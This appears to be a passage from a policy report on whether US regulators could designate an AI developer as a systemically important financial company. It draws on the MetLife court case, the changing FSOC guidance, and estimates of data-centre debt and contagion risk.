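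FSOC worried mainly that many of the insurers' customers might cash in their policies at the same time. The insurer would then have to sell bonds and other investments quickly, which could push down prices and hurt other holders. FSOC also pointed to losses for the banks and other companies that dealt with the insurers. Roy Woodall, FSOC's own insurance expert, dissented on Prudential because he thought policy surrenders on that scale were implausible.

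GE Capital financed equipment, aircraft and consumer purchases, and it borrowed heavily through commercial paper, short-term debt that money market funds buy. FSOC feared that if GE Capital got into trouble, those funds would take losses, as the Reserve Primary Fund had on Lehman, and that many businesses would lose a source of credit.

In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. It separated the US consumer-credit business, now called Synchrony, and sold its US online deposit business to Goldman Sachs. By the time FSOC lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital no longer owned a US bank, had cut its assets by more than half, and had greatly reduced its short-term borrowing.

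General Electric's case is the best evidence that designation can change a company's structure. The company said publicly that it wanted to end its designation, and its changes addressed the risks FSOC had identified. But it had been shrinking its finance arm since the 2008 crisis, and many investors preferred its industrial businesses. Designation probably sped up the sale and influenced which parts the company sold, though it's hard to say how much it would have sold otherwise.

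The other FSOC votes make the effect look less reliable. AIG had also sold businesses and reduced its risks by 2017. Prudential, however, had more than $800 billion in assets when it left, more than when FSOC designated it. FSOC's assessment of the danger had changed more than Prudential's business. The Congressional Research Service warns that new FSOC members may reverse their predecessors' decisions for reasons unrelated to the company.

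A developer could try to escape designation by cutting its computing commitments, which would reduce the risk. It could also have a separate company sign the contracts and lease the chips. That would make the developer look safer while leaving the same lenders exposed, so FSOC would need to examine the whole arrangement before lifting the designation.

### How the guidance has changed

Because section 113 leaves so much open, FSOC publishes guidance on how it will use it. The guidance has changed with the party in the White House. The latest proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would mostly restore the 2019 version:

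| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try industry-wide measures before designation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely distress is | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a "threat" | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

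The 2012 guidance also had a numerical screen, which FSOC dropped in 2019. A company came up for review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Anthropic and OpenAI now meet the asset threshold, but their computing commitments would not have counted as debt, so the screen could have missed their largest obligations.

FSOC's ten voting members unanimously approved the 2023 changes, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Finalizes Revised Guidance on Nonbank SIFI Designations* (2023). ("SIFI," short for systemically important financial institution, is the common name for a designated company.) On March 25, 2026, under a different administration, FSOC voted unanimously to propose undoing most of those changes, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues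 Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

Under the proposal, FSOC would start with an "activities-based approach". It would look for risky products or practices across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a particular company only if that did not work.

This order makes sense for a practice that many regulated firms share, but it fits an AI developer badly because no financial regulator oversees the sale of access to models. In that case, FSOC can recommend legislation, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not acted on any of FSOC's recommendations so far. The 2019 guidance did name activities outside regulators' reach as one of the rare cases that might justify designation, so an official could cite it to argue for designating an AI developer.

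The proposed cost-benefit analysis would be hard to do for an AI developer. FSOC would count as benefits a less likely or less severe financial crisis and the removal of any "too big to fail" subsidy. The costs would include compliance, more expensive funding and possible harm to the company's ability to innovate. But the Fed writes its standards only after designation, so FSOC would not know what they would cost. For a company that resembles a bank, FSOC could base its estimate on the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. Those rules are a poor proxy for a developer, which does not resemble a bank, and its lawyers could challenge any estimate on many grounds.

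FSOC would also assess how likely the company is to fall into distress, assuming a weak economy and a strained financial sector. It would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely. In assessing OpenAI, FSOC might look at the company's cash burn, dependence on new funding and computing commitments.

Under the proposal, FSOC would for the first time consider obstacles to economic growth and "economic security" when identifying risks to financial stability (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). FSOC describes economic security as the country's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets". An official could argue for designation on the grounds that a developer's collapse would hold back growth. The developer could reply that Fed supervision would also hold back growth, and the proposal supports this reply more strongly because FSOC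 repeatedly warns in it about the burden of regulation.

Finally, after the preliminary review, FSOC would tell a company how it could reduce the risk, and would generally expect a fix within 180 days. If FSOC waited out that period and then used the full 120 days for notice and hearing, ten months would pass before a final decision, not counting the in-depth review in between. FSOC could still use the emergency waiver.

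### The dispute over the proposal

FSOC justifies the changes by arguing that risks often arise from practices common to many companies. It says that designating one company can put it at a disadvantage while its competitors continue the same practices, and that existing regulators usually know the business better. FSOC concedes that its approach may delay action in cases where designation would be more effective.

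Critics think delay is the main problem. In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club argue that the proposal would make dangerous firms harder to designate. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) names insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms as the companies that might escape designation. The law firm Debevoise agrees about the effect, concluding in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

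The critics are right about the direction of the change, but the easier 2023 rules did not produce a designation either. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has designated no firm in over a decade. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of federal inspectors general (CIGFO), found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for the committee to consider. The 2023 guidance was in force for only the last eight months of that period, so its trial was short. Still, the Treasury Secretary's willingness to designate probably matters more than which guidance applies.

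The proposal was not final as of July 15, 2026. FSOC members heard a summary of the public comments that day and said they would keep working toward a final version (U.S. Treasury, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026*, 2026). They also heard from FSOC's working group on AI. The votes at the next meeting, on September 29, were on the budget and the previous minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) applies until FSOC adopts a replacement, so an official should check for a final notice before starting a review.

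Congress could settle part of the argument by passing the FSOC Improvement Act (H.R. 3682), which would require FSOC to consider, before designating a company, whether any other action could reduce the risk. The Congressional Research Service listed the bill among the proposals before Congress in November 2025. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill overlaps with the 2026 proposal but would be harder to reverse, because a later council can replace guidance after a round of public comment, while only Congress could remove a requirement written into section 113.

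## How MetLife overturned its designation in court

In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded FSOC's designation of the insurer MetLife, and the government later dropped its appeal. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, she found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it, had assumed damage to the economy instead of estimating it, and had refused to consider what designation would cost. She did not find that MetLife was safe. No other designated company has taken FSOC to court, so the case is the best guide to what an AI developer's lawyers would argue.

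### What FSOC decided in December 2014

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the following year, FSOC staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages during the evaluation. FSOC proposed the designation in September 2014, heard MetLife in person in November and voted to designate the company on December 18, 17 months after the first notice.

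In its public explanation, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, 2014) argued that distress at MetLife could spread in two main ways. The first was exposure, meaning losses for the firms and people MetLife owed money to. FSOC listed about $126 billion of exposures in the capital markets. The largest was $52 billion of funding agreements and similar borrowing, in which an insurer takes investors' money and promises to repay it with interest. Another $30 billion was cash MetLife held as collateral for securities it had lent out. FSOC calculated that as many as 65 money market funds could fall below $1 a share if MetLife defaulted on the securities backed by its funding agreements.

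The second was a rushed sale of assets, which FSOC also feared at the other insurers. Customers could withdraw about $49 billion from their policies with little or no penalty, and investors could refuse to renew about $35 billion of notes. MetLife's holdings of US corporate bonds equaled more than four days of average trading in that market, and its asset-backed securities equaled more than 12 days of average trading in theirs.

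FSOC also considered whether MetLife provided a critical service that nobody else could replace. It concluded that most of MetLife's markets were competitive and that other insurers could probably take over its customers. An official seeking to designate an AI developer would probably rely heavily on this third route, because many firms may depend on the developer's models. The MetLife ruling is almost no help in assessing this route, because FSOC did not base the designation on it.

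Two caveats in FSOC's explanation later helped MetLife. FSOC acknowledged that its exposure figures were gross, meaning they did not subtract collateral or the money creditors might recover. It also wrote that it had not concluded MetLife was likely to become distressed, only that distress could threaten financial stability "if it were to occur".

### The dissents

The vote was nine to one, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's minutes (2014). Roy Woodall, the independent insurance expert who had also dissented on Prudential, voted against. Adam Hamm, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, had no vote but recorded his opposition.

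The national association of state insurance regulators supported MetLife on appeal. According to Reuters, it complained that FSOC had discounted state regulation and the council's own insurance expert "in favor of speculation". The association argued that FSOC's assumptions about how customers and regulators would react to distress had no basis in history.

Collyer did not base her ruling on the dissents, but an AI developer could make a similar complaint more easily because FSOC has no seat for an AI expert. Outside technical advice would weaken that complaint.

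### MetLife's claims

MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, becoming the first designated nonbank company to do so, according to *MetLife Sifi fight draws in state regulators*. Congress chose the "arbitrary and capricious" standard for these lawsuits, which requires a judge to uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. But if FSOC fails that test, section 113 directs the judge to rescind the designation, so one serious flaw can undo the whole decision.

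| MetLife's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| It was not eligible, because its foreign business did not count as financial | Lost |
| FSOC broke its promise to assess MetLife's vulnerability to distress | Won |
| FSOC did not show the degree of damage that its guidance called for | Won in part |
| FSOC wrongly refused to consider the cost of designation | Won |
| Other arguments | Not decided |

The court did not decide one argument, that FSOC could not designate an insurer before the Fed had written rules for insurers. On appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation added that FSOC had denied MetLife a fair hearing, according to the foundation's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018). An AI developer could raise both points too.

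### The eligibility argument that failed

MetLife argued that it did not meet the 85 percent test. The section 4(k) list of financial activities refers to insurance "in any State" and to investments made under "relevant State law", which MetLife took to exclude business abroad. More than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue were outside the United States. If these did not count as financial, MetLife would have fallen below 85 percent on both measures.

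FSOC pointed out that MetLife had told the Fed the opposite. In 2000, when MetLife wanted the privileges of a financial holding company, its lawyers wrote that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. Their list included insurance businesses in Uruguay and Indonesia.

MetLife had changed its argument about investments by the time of the ruling. Collyer held that MetLife had raised the new argument too late and that the argument would have failed anyway. She added that the foreign assets were at least "related to" MetLife's financial activities. Revenue must be "derived" from financial activities, but assets need only be related to them, and courts read "related to" broadly.

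That reading makes the asset test somewhat easier for FSOC to meet, but a developer's chips would still not count as financial assets unless the developer had a financial activity for them to relate to. FSOC could also quote any earlier filing in which a developer described itself to regulators as a payments company or a lender, while Anthropic could cite the software industry code in its registration statement.

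### The missing assessment of vulnerability

In its 2012 guidance, FSOC sorted the statutory factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and the availability of substitutes to judge how badly a company's distress would hurt others, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress.

When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six categories only to assess the effects of distress. It said that neither the act nor the guidance required it to estimate how likely distress was. Collyer found this "undeniably inconsistent" with the guidance.

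An agency may change its policy, but under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television* it must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. FSOC could not meet that condition because its lawyers insisted in court that its position had never changed. At the hearing they also argued, as a fallback, that any change was justified because a test of likelihood would be "unduly high and falsely precise". Collyer replied that FSOC had originally made this point to interpret the act, not to justify departing from the guidance.

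FSOC argued that it could assess vulnerability without estimating probability. The judge rejected that distinction partly because the guidance described some companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable", which is weak evidence that FSOC had promised to estimate probabilities. This is the weakest step in her reasoning, but MetLife did not need it to win, because FSOC had promised at least some assessment of vulnerability and then used the three categories for something else.

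Collyer did not hold that Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to assess a company's vulnerability. She accepted that FSOC could interpret the act differently if it explained the change. This part of the case therefore matters only if FSOC has promised that assessment in the guidance in force. FSOC made no such promise in its 2023 guidance, but its 2026 proposal would restore it.

### Exposures are not losses

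FSOC had also written in 2012 that it would find a threat to financial stability only if the disruption would be severe enough to "inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that FSOC had never applied this standard to MetLife. It added up what MetLife owed others, said that they "could" suffer losses, and assumed that the losses would do serious damage. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," she wrote. FSOC did not estimate how large the losses would be, which firms would have to cut back, or how markets would become unstable.

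MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its exposure figures. FSOC refused, arguing that creditors might sell the collateral and drive down prices. Judge Collyer answered that this danger would come from asset sales, not exposure, and that FSOC had estimated neither.

FSOC could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to a company that owns chips and leases them to the developer, and the developer stops paying. The bank's exposure is $10 billion, but if it can sell the chips for $6 billion, it loses $4 billion. If other lenders are selling chips at the same time and the price falls to $4 billion, it loses $6 billion. FSOC would need to estimate both sale prices and compare the resulting losses with the bank's capital. It should not report a $10 billion exposure and then add the fall in chip prices to it.

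In a December 2016 letter to the appeals court, MetLife compared the losses banks would suffer if it failed with two settlements just reached with the US government, Deutsche Bank's for $7.2 billion and Credit Suisse's for more than $5 billion. MetLife (2016) argued that such penalties far exceeded what any of the world's most systemically important banks stood to lose, so its failure would not seriously weaken them. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because FSOC was worried about many firms taking losses together during a crisis. A bank that can pay a large penalty in an ordinary year may not be able to absorb the same loss in a panic.

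Collyer also remarked that FSOC's focus on interconnectedness would have suited the activities ground in section 113. FSOC used the distress ground, which requires a causal link between the company's distress and damage to the financial system. An official might therefore prefer the activities ground for an AI developer with many business partners. FSOC would still need evidence that the developer's activities could threaten financial stability under its own definition of that threat.

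### The cost of designation

FSOC openly declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that Dodd-Frank did not require it to. Collyer held that FSOC had to consider the cost, relying on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided nine months earlier.

In that case, Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants' emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year but treated cost as irrelevant to whether it should regulate. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot reasonably call a rule appropriate while ignoring what it costs.

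Collyer applied this to MetLife in three steps:

1. Section 113 tells FSOC to consider, besides the ten listed factors, any other "risk-related" factors it "deems appropriate". The word "appropriate" normally includes cost.
2. Cost can be related to risk. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in regulatory costs could make it more vulnerable to distress, and FSOC had not answered.
3. FSOC could not excuse itself by saying that the costs would be unknown until the Fed wrote its rules. It had called cost irrelevant when it made the decision, and a court judges a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

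In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *FSOC Accountability* (2015), the life insurers' trade association warned that designation could also weaken insurers by making it harder for them to compete if the Fed's capital rules differed materially from the states' rules. An AI developer could make a strong version of this argument. If FSOC designated OpenAI but not Google, investors might expect lower returns from OpenAI and invest less in it. Because OpenAI depends on new funding, designation could cause the distress that FSOC wanted to prevent.

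### The appeal and its end

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, who chaired FSOC, said he strongly disagreed with the ruling and that it made the financial system less secure, according to American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council*. FSOC appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in October 2016. President Trump took office three months later and in April 2017 ordered the Treasury to review how FSOC designated companies. The court put the appeal on hold that August at MetLife's request, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported MetLife.

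The Treasury finished its review in November and recommended that FSOC assess how likely a company was to fall into distress and designate it only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. On January 18, 2018, FSOC and MetLife filed a *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018), and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2018) dismissed the appeal five days later without deciding it. Steven Mnuchin, Lew's successor, said in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Secretary Mnuchin Statement on the MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that a majority of FSOC's voting members had recommended the settlement.

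MetLife also agreed to join FSOC in asking Collyer to vacate, or cancel, the part of her opinion about cost. They would not ask her to vacate the rest, according to Business Wire's *MetLife And FSOC File Motion To Dismiss Appeal In SIFI Litigation* (2018). The court's docket would show the result of that request, which matters to any official who wants to rely on the cost ruling.

Even the parts of the district court's decision that nobody asked to vacate are only persuasive to other judges, not binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could sue in San Francisco, where they are headquartered, or in Washington, depending on which court looked friendlier. FSOC would therefore have to prepare a record that could survive in both.

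### The dispute over the ruling

Dennis Kelleher, who runs Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the ruling "a dangerous development" in ThinkAdvisor's *Judge Overturns MetLife SIFI Designation* (2016).

Their main objection concerns likelihood. Congress wrote Title I to prevent rare disasters and let FSOC act when a company's distress "could" threaten financial stability. A large company usually looks healthy until shortly before it fails, so a regulator that had to show failure was likely would usually act too late. Even a small chance of failure can justify a great deal of prevention. If a company has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each year and its failure would do $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year.

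The reply is that this calculation also needs a probability. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, expected damage falls to $100 million a year, and supervision might cost more than it saves. In testimony to Congress before the ruling, Macey (2015), a law professor, criticized FSOC for refusing to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely.

Macey seems right that FSOC should have considered the likelihood of distress, at least roughly. But the critics' objection matters less to the ruling than it first appears, because Collyer required FSOC to do what it had promised or explain why not, rather than to prove that distress was likely. Her demand for loss estimates also fits a law about rare events, since FSOC can assume that a company fails and still estimate who would lose how much.

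The objection to Collyer's cost ruling is stronger. None of the ten factors in section 113 mentions cost, although Congress expressly required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in Dodd-Frank. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting FSOC, argued that FSOC could not calculate costs because the Fed sets the standards only after designation. It also accused Collyer of substituting her own judgment for FSOC's.

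Collyer answered that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments in *Michigan v. EPA*. But the power-plant law in that case made "appropriate" part of the test for whether to regulate at all. In section 113, the word appears only in a catch-all at the end of a list of factors, and FSOC decides which extra factors are appropriate. Collyer is more convincing on the narrower point that FSOC should consider the risk that supervision might push a company toward failure, but that does not mean FSOC must weigh every compliance cost against every benefit.

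An official should estimate the costs anyway. Collyer objected that FSOC refused to consider them at all, so a rough range with stated assumptions would be much easier to defend than no estimate.

### Reading "financial" broadly after Loper Bright

FSOC asked Collyer to defer to its interpretation of Dodd-Frank under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. FSOC still lost to MetLife. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so an agency's reading now counts only as far as it persuades the judge.

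The change would hurt FSOC most if it tried to stretch the word "financial" to cover an AI developer, for example by arguing that selling access to models amounts to processing "economic" data. Before 2024, FSOC could have won by showing that this reading was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this reading is the best one of a list that Congress wrote in 1999 mainly for the owners of banks. The developer would also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before claiming power over a question of major economic importance.

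*Loper Bright* left some deference in place. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Supreme Court mentioned "appropriate" as a word that may do so. FSOC could use this against Collyer's cost ruling by arguing that Congress left the choice of additional risk factors to FSOC. Courts also still defer to reasonable findings of fact and predictions, such as an estimate of how much a lender would lose.

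*Loper Bright* is less likely to undermine the part of the ruling that went against MetLife, because Collyer based it on the wording of the act and the ordinary meaning of "related to" rather than on deference to FSOC.

### A checklist for a later designation

Most of these items come from mistakes Collyer identified, but the one on critical services covers a route she did not have to examine.

| What FSOC should do | What the record for an AI developer would have to contain |
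|---|---|
| Establish that the company is financial | Two years of accounts, matching revenue or assets to items on the section 4(k) list |
| Defend its reading of the law | Reasons why that reading is the best one, without relying on deference |
| Choose a ground and keep to it | Separate findings for distress and for activities if FSOC relies on both |
| Follow the guidance in force | Evidence that FSOC kept each commitment, or an open explanation of any change |
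| Assess vulnerability | Months of cash left, non-cancellable computing payments and reliance on new funding |
| Estimate losses | Each major lender's and supplier's loss after collateral, compared with its capital |
| Count each loss once | Separate estimates for unpaid debts and for falling chip prices |
| Connect the losses to the economy | Which firms would cut lending or investment, by how much, and in which markets |
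| Show that a service is critical, if FSOC relies on that | Which financial firms need the models for essential work, and how long they would take to switch |
| Consider costs | A range for the cost of Fed supervision and its effect on the developer's funding |
| Answer the company's objections | A reply to each one in the final decision, because lawyers cannot supply missing reasons later |

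## Assessing whether an AI developer's failure would threaten financial stability

An official who got past the 85 percent test would still need evidence that the developer's failure could damage the financial system, and the MetLife ruling shows how specific that evidence has to be. On the figures available in autumn 2026, the failure of OpenAI or Anthropic alone would cost shareholders and suppliers a great deal but probably would not cause a financial crisis. The more serious danger is that such a failure would make investors doubt AI companies in general when the companies that build data centers have borrowed heavily.

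FSOC considers four ways a company's trouble can spread: losses for its creditors and business partners, forced sales of assets, the loss of a critical service, and contagion to similar companies. The same evidence matters for liquidation under Title II, which requires officials to find that the company's failure, and its treatment under ordinary bankruptcy law, would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability. Officials therefore also need to know how well the failure could be managed under Chapter 11.

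### Which harms count

If OpenAI closed, its staff would lose their jobs, many businesses would lose tools they use every day, and a foreign government might try to steal its model weights in the confusion. The theft could easily be the worst of these harms. But under Dodd-Frank, FSOC can count them only if they also impair lending, payments or financial markets. Under its 2026 proposal, FSOC would consider "economic security" when looking for risks, but it would still have to show a threat to financial stability before designating a company.

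The official also has to separate the harm done by a developer's failure from the harm done by whatever made it fail. If OpenAI failed because its customers had moved to Anthropic, demand for computing would survive and other developers could lease its data centers. If it failed because customers would not pay enough for AI from any company, then chips and data centers would lose value everywhere, even if the government kept OpenAI open. The distress ground in section 113 requires a link between the company's distress and the damage, so FSOC could not attribute all the damage from a general fall in demand to one developer.

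### Losses to lenders and suppliers

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at data-center borrowing in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This debt made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The largest US bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to large technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities.

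That $1 trillion is far more than one developer's failure could put at risk, since it includes loans to electricity companies and to large, profitable companies such as Microsoft. A narrower starting point is the almost $100 billion that OpenAI's partners had borrowed to build for it, according to figures Warren cited in January 2026. If that sum has since doubled and lenders recovered 60 percent of it, they would lose $80 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks absorbed about $550 billion of hypothetical losses and stayed above their minimum capital. Banks would bear only part of the $80 billion, because many of the lenders are not banks.

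The estimate is rough, and it would be worse in a recession, when banks would also be losing money on other loans. Even so, the central banks' assessments are consistent with it. The Fed considers US banks sound, with capital close to record levels, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially hurt euro-area banks through their direct holdings, but could hurt them through their links with other financial firms.

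High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses, often with ordinary savers' money) hold the riskier slices of data-center debt, and they are harder to assess. Business development companies were already limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026, and more money was leaving them than coming in. Such limits let a fund avoid selling its loans in a hurry, but they can also frighten investors into withdrawing from other funds while they still can. A fund that is short of cash also lends less to borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

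Suppliers' losses are easy to exaggerate, because a long contract is much larger than the sum the supplier has at risk at any one time. Suppose a cloud company has a $100 billion contract with a developer and has spent $30 billion on chips and buildings. If the developer fails, the cloud company does not have to pay for data centers it has not started. If it can also earn back $20 billion from other tenants, it loses $10 billion plus the profit it had expected.

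The Fed's much-quoted $3 trillion is the sum of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle). It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, but adding OpenAI's $1.4 trillion would count some data centers twice, because OpenAI's payments to Oracle help Oracle pay for its own leases.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, an advisory firm's newsletter, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings:

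| Type of obligation, around June 30, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion |

The guarantees are the smallest item but the most relevant, because a guarantor has to pay when another company fails. In August 2026, after the date of these figures, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at a data-center campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to pay rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia must pay after "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", so an AI developer's failure could directly cause losses at its supplier. But the guarantee takes effect only as each lease begins, and it shrinks over 20 years, so a failure in 2027 would probably cost Nvidia much less than the maximum.

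### Forced sales of chips, data centers and shares

An AI developer owns little whose sale would push down prices for other firms, which is the effect FSOC feared from MetLife's bond sales. Its most marketable assets are Treasury bills and similar investments. If Anthropic's holdings of roughly $203 billion were all in Treasury securities, they would equal about a fifth of the roughly $1 trillion traded in that market each day. MetLife's corporate bonds equaled more than four days of trading in the corporate bond market. A developer in trouble would also sell gradually, as its expenses came due, and would have little left to sell by the time it failed.

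Chips are a bigger concern, although the sellers would mostly be the developer's landlords and their lenders. Few financial firms own chips, but many have lent against them. If one lender seized a failed landlord's chips and sold them cheaply, every other chip-backed loan would look less safe. AI companies say advanced chips stay useful for up to six years, but skeptics think it is much less. A lender who has to sell in the fourth year could therefore get very little for the chips, even without a rush of other sellers.

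樊 reports that chip makers often guarantee the future value of their chips that secure loans. If a lender was promised $6 billion for used chips but could sell them for only $4 billion, the chip maker would pay the $2 billion difference. This protects the lender well if a single borrower fails. But in a general slump, the chip maker would face many such claims just as its sales of new chips fell.

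Data centers are slow to sell, but their owners face less pressure to sell quickly if the buildings have power and a possible tenant. A half-finished building designed for one developer is worth much less. An official estimating losses would need to know how many of the buildings backing the debt were finished, connected to the grid and suitable for another company's chips.

A fall in the developer's share price could threaten financial stability if shareholders bought with borrowed money, because their lenders may demand cash as the price falls, forcing them to sell other assets. Shareholders who did not borrow could lose their whole investment without having to sell anything else. The Fed found that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since its data began in 2013 and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. If those funds sold government bonds to cover losses on AI shares,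 they could disrupt a market that banks and companies depend on daily.

### Losing access to the models

A developer's failure could also matter because banks, insurers and exchanges use its models. The ECB warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) makes a similar point about common technologies. Neither warning establishes that any single developer is critical. A bank that lost its coding assistant would write software more slowly, but its customers could still withdraw money. If it lost the model it uses to screen payments for fraud, it might have to delay those payments.

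FSOC could use the Office of Financial Research to find out which kind of use is common. The Office can require information from banks and insurers even when it has no authority over the developer. It could ask each large firm which essential tasks depend on which model, and what the firm would do if that model became unavailable for a day, a week or permanently.

How quickly a customer could switch depends on what it has built around the model. These times are estimates based on the work involved:

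| User | What switching involves | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a chatbot | Opening an account with a rival and losing some saved history | Minutes |
| Business whose software sends requests to a model | Changing the connection, rewriting instructions and repeating tests | Days to weeks |
| Business with a customized model or many AI agents | Training a replacement, then rebuilding its tools and access permissions | Weeks to months |
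| Bank using a model for credit or fraud decisions | All of the above, plus independent checks of the new model and its supplier | Months |

Sacks's remark that other developers would replace one that failed is therefore right for most users but too optimistic for some of those that matter most to FSOC. A bank could shorten the delay in switching by testing a second model in advance.

Rivals would also need enough computing capacity to serve the new customers. Suppose a failed developer handled 40 of every 100 units of work, and its rivals handled 60 but had capacity for 66. They could take over 6 of the 40 units immediately, or 15 percent. The remaining 34 would have to wait until the rivals leased more machines.

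The chips that the failed developer rented would still exist, and their owners would be eager to lease them to another company. A rival would have to sign leases, install its models and adapt its software if it normally used different chips. That might take weeks for a data center with common Nvidia chips and longer elsewhere. In the meantime, rivals could raise prices or limit use. Banks would probably be among the first served, because they can pay more for an essential task than a student can pay for help with homework. The shortage might therefore do little harm to the financial system, even if it was unpleasant for the public.

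Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also help, because a bank that can run one on rented machines is less dependent on any one developer. The Bank of England worries about these models, however, because criminals can remove their safeguards.

Some customers might not have to switch. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the holder of such a license keep using the technology if a bankrupt owner abandons the contract. Microsoft could then continue serving its own cloud customers, though OpenAI would no longer be improving the models.

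### Contagion and the autumn 2026 sell-off

AI companies share investors, suppliers and assumptions about future demand. If OpenAI failed, a lender to another developer's data center would have to consider whether that developer could fail too. In the November 16 speech that Lichtenberg quotes, Fed governor Michael Barr warned that opaque financing can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had made a similar point six days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

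Market participants share the concern. The Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms in September and October, and 20 of them (87 percent) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. With so few respondents, the survey is better evidence of a change in mood than of how likely a crisis is.

On November 26, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. It also estimated that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded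 $4 trillion.

*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB also arrived at a figure above $4 trillion, but for commitments that do not appear on large technology companies' books. The Fed's corresponding figure is $3 trillion. The gap between these totals is a sign of how hard the commitments are to measure, and none is an estimate of losses.

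A sharp fall in AI shares that autumn provided a partial test of contagion. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, though prices then partly recovered. The loss was more than two and a half times Anthropic's valuation at its listing. Some hedge funds made the fall steeper by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets.

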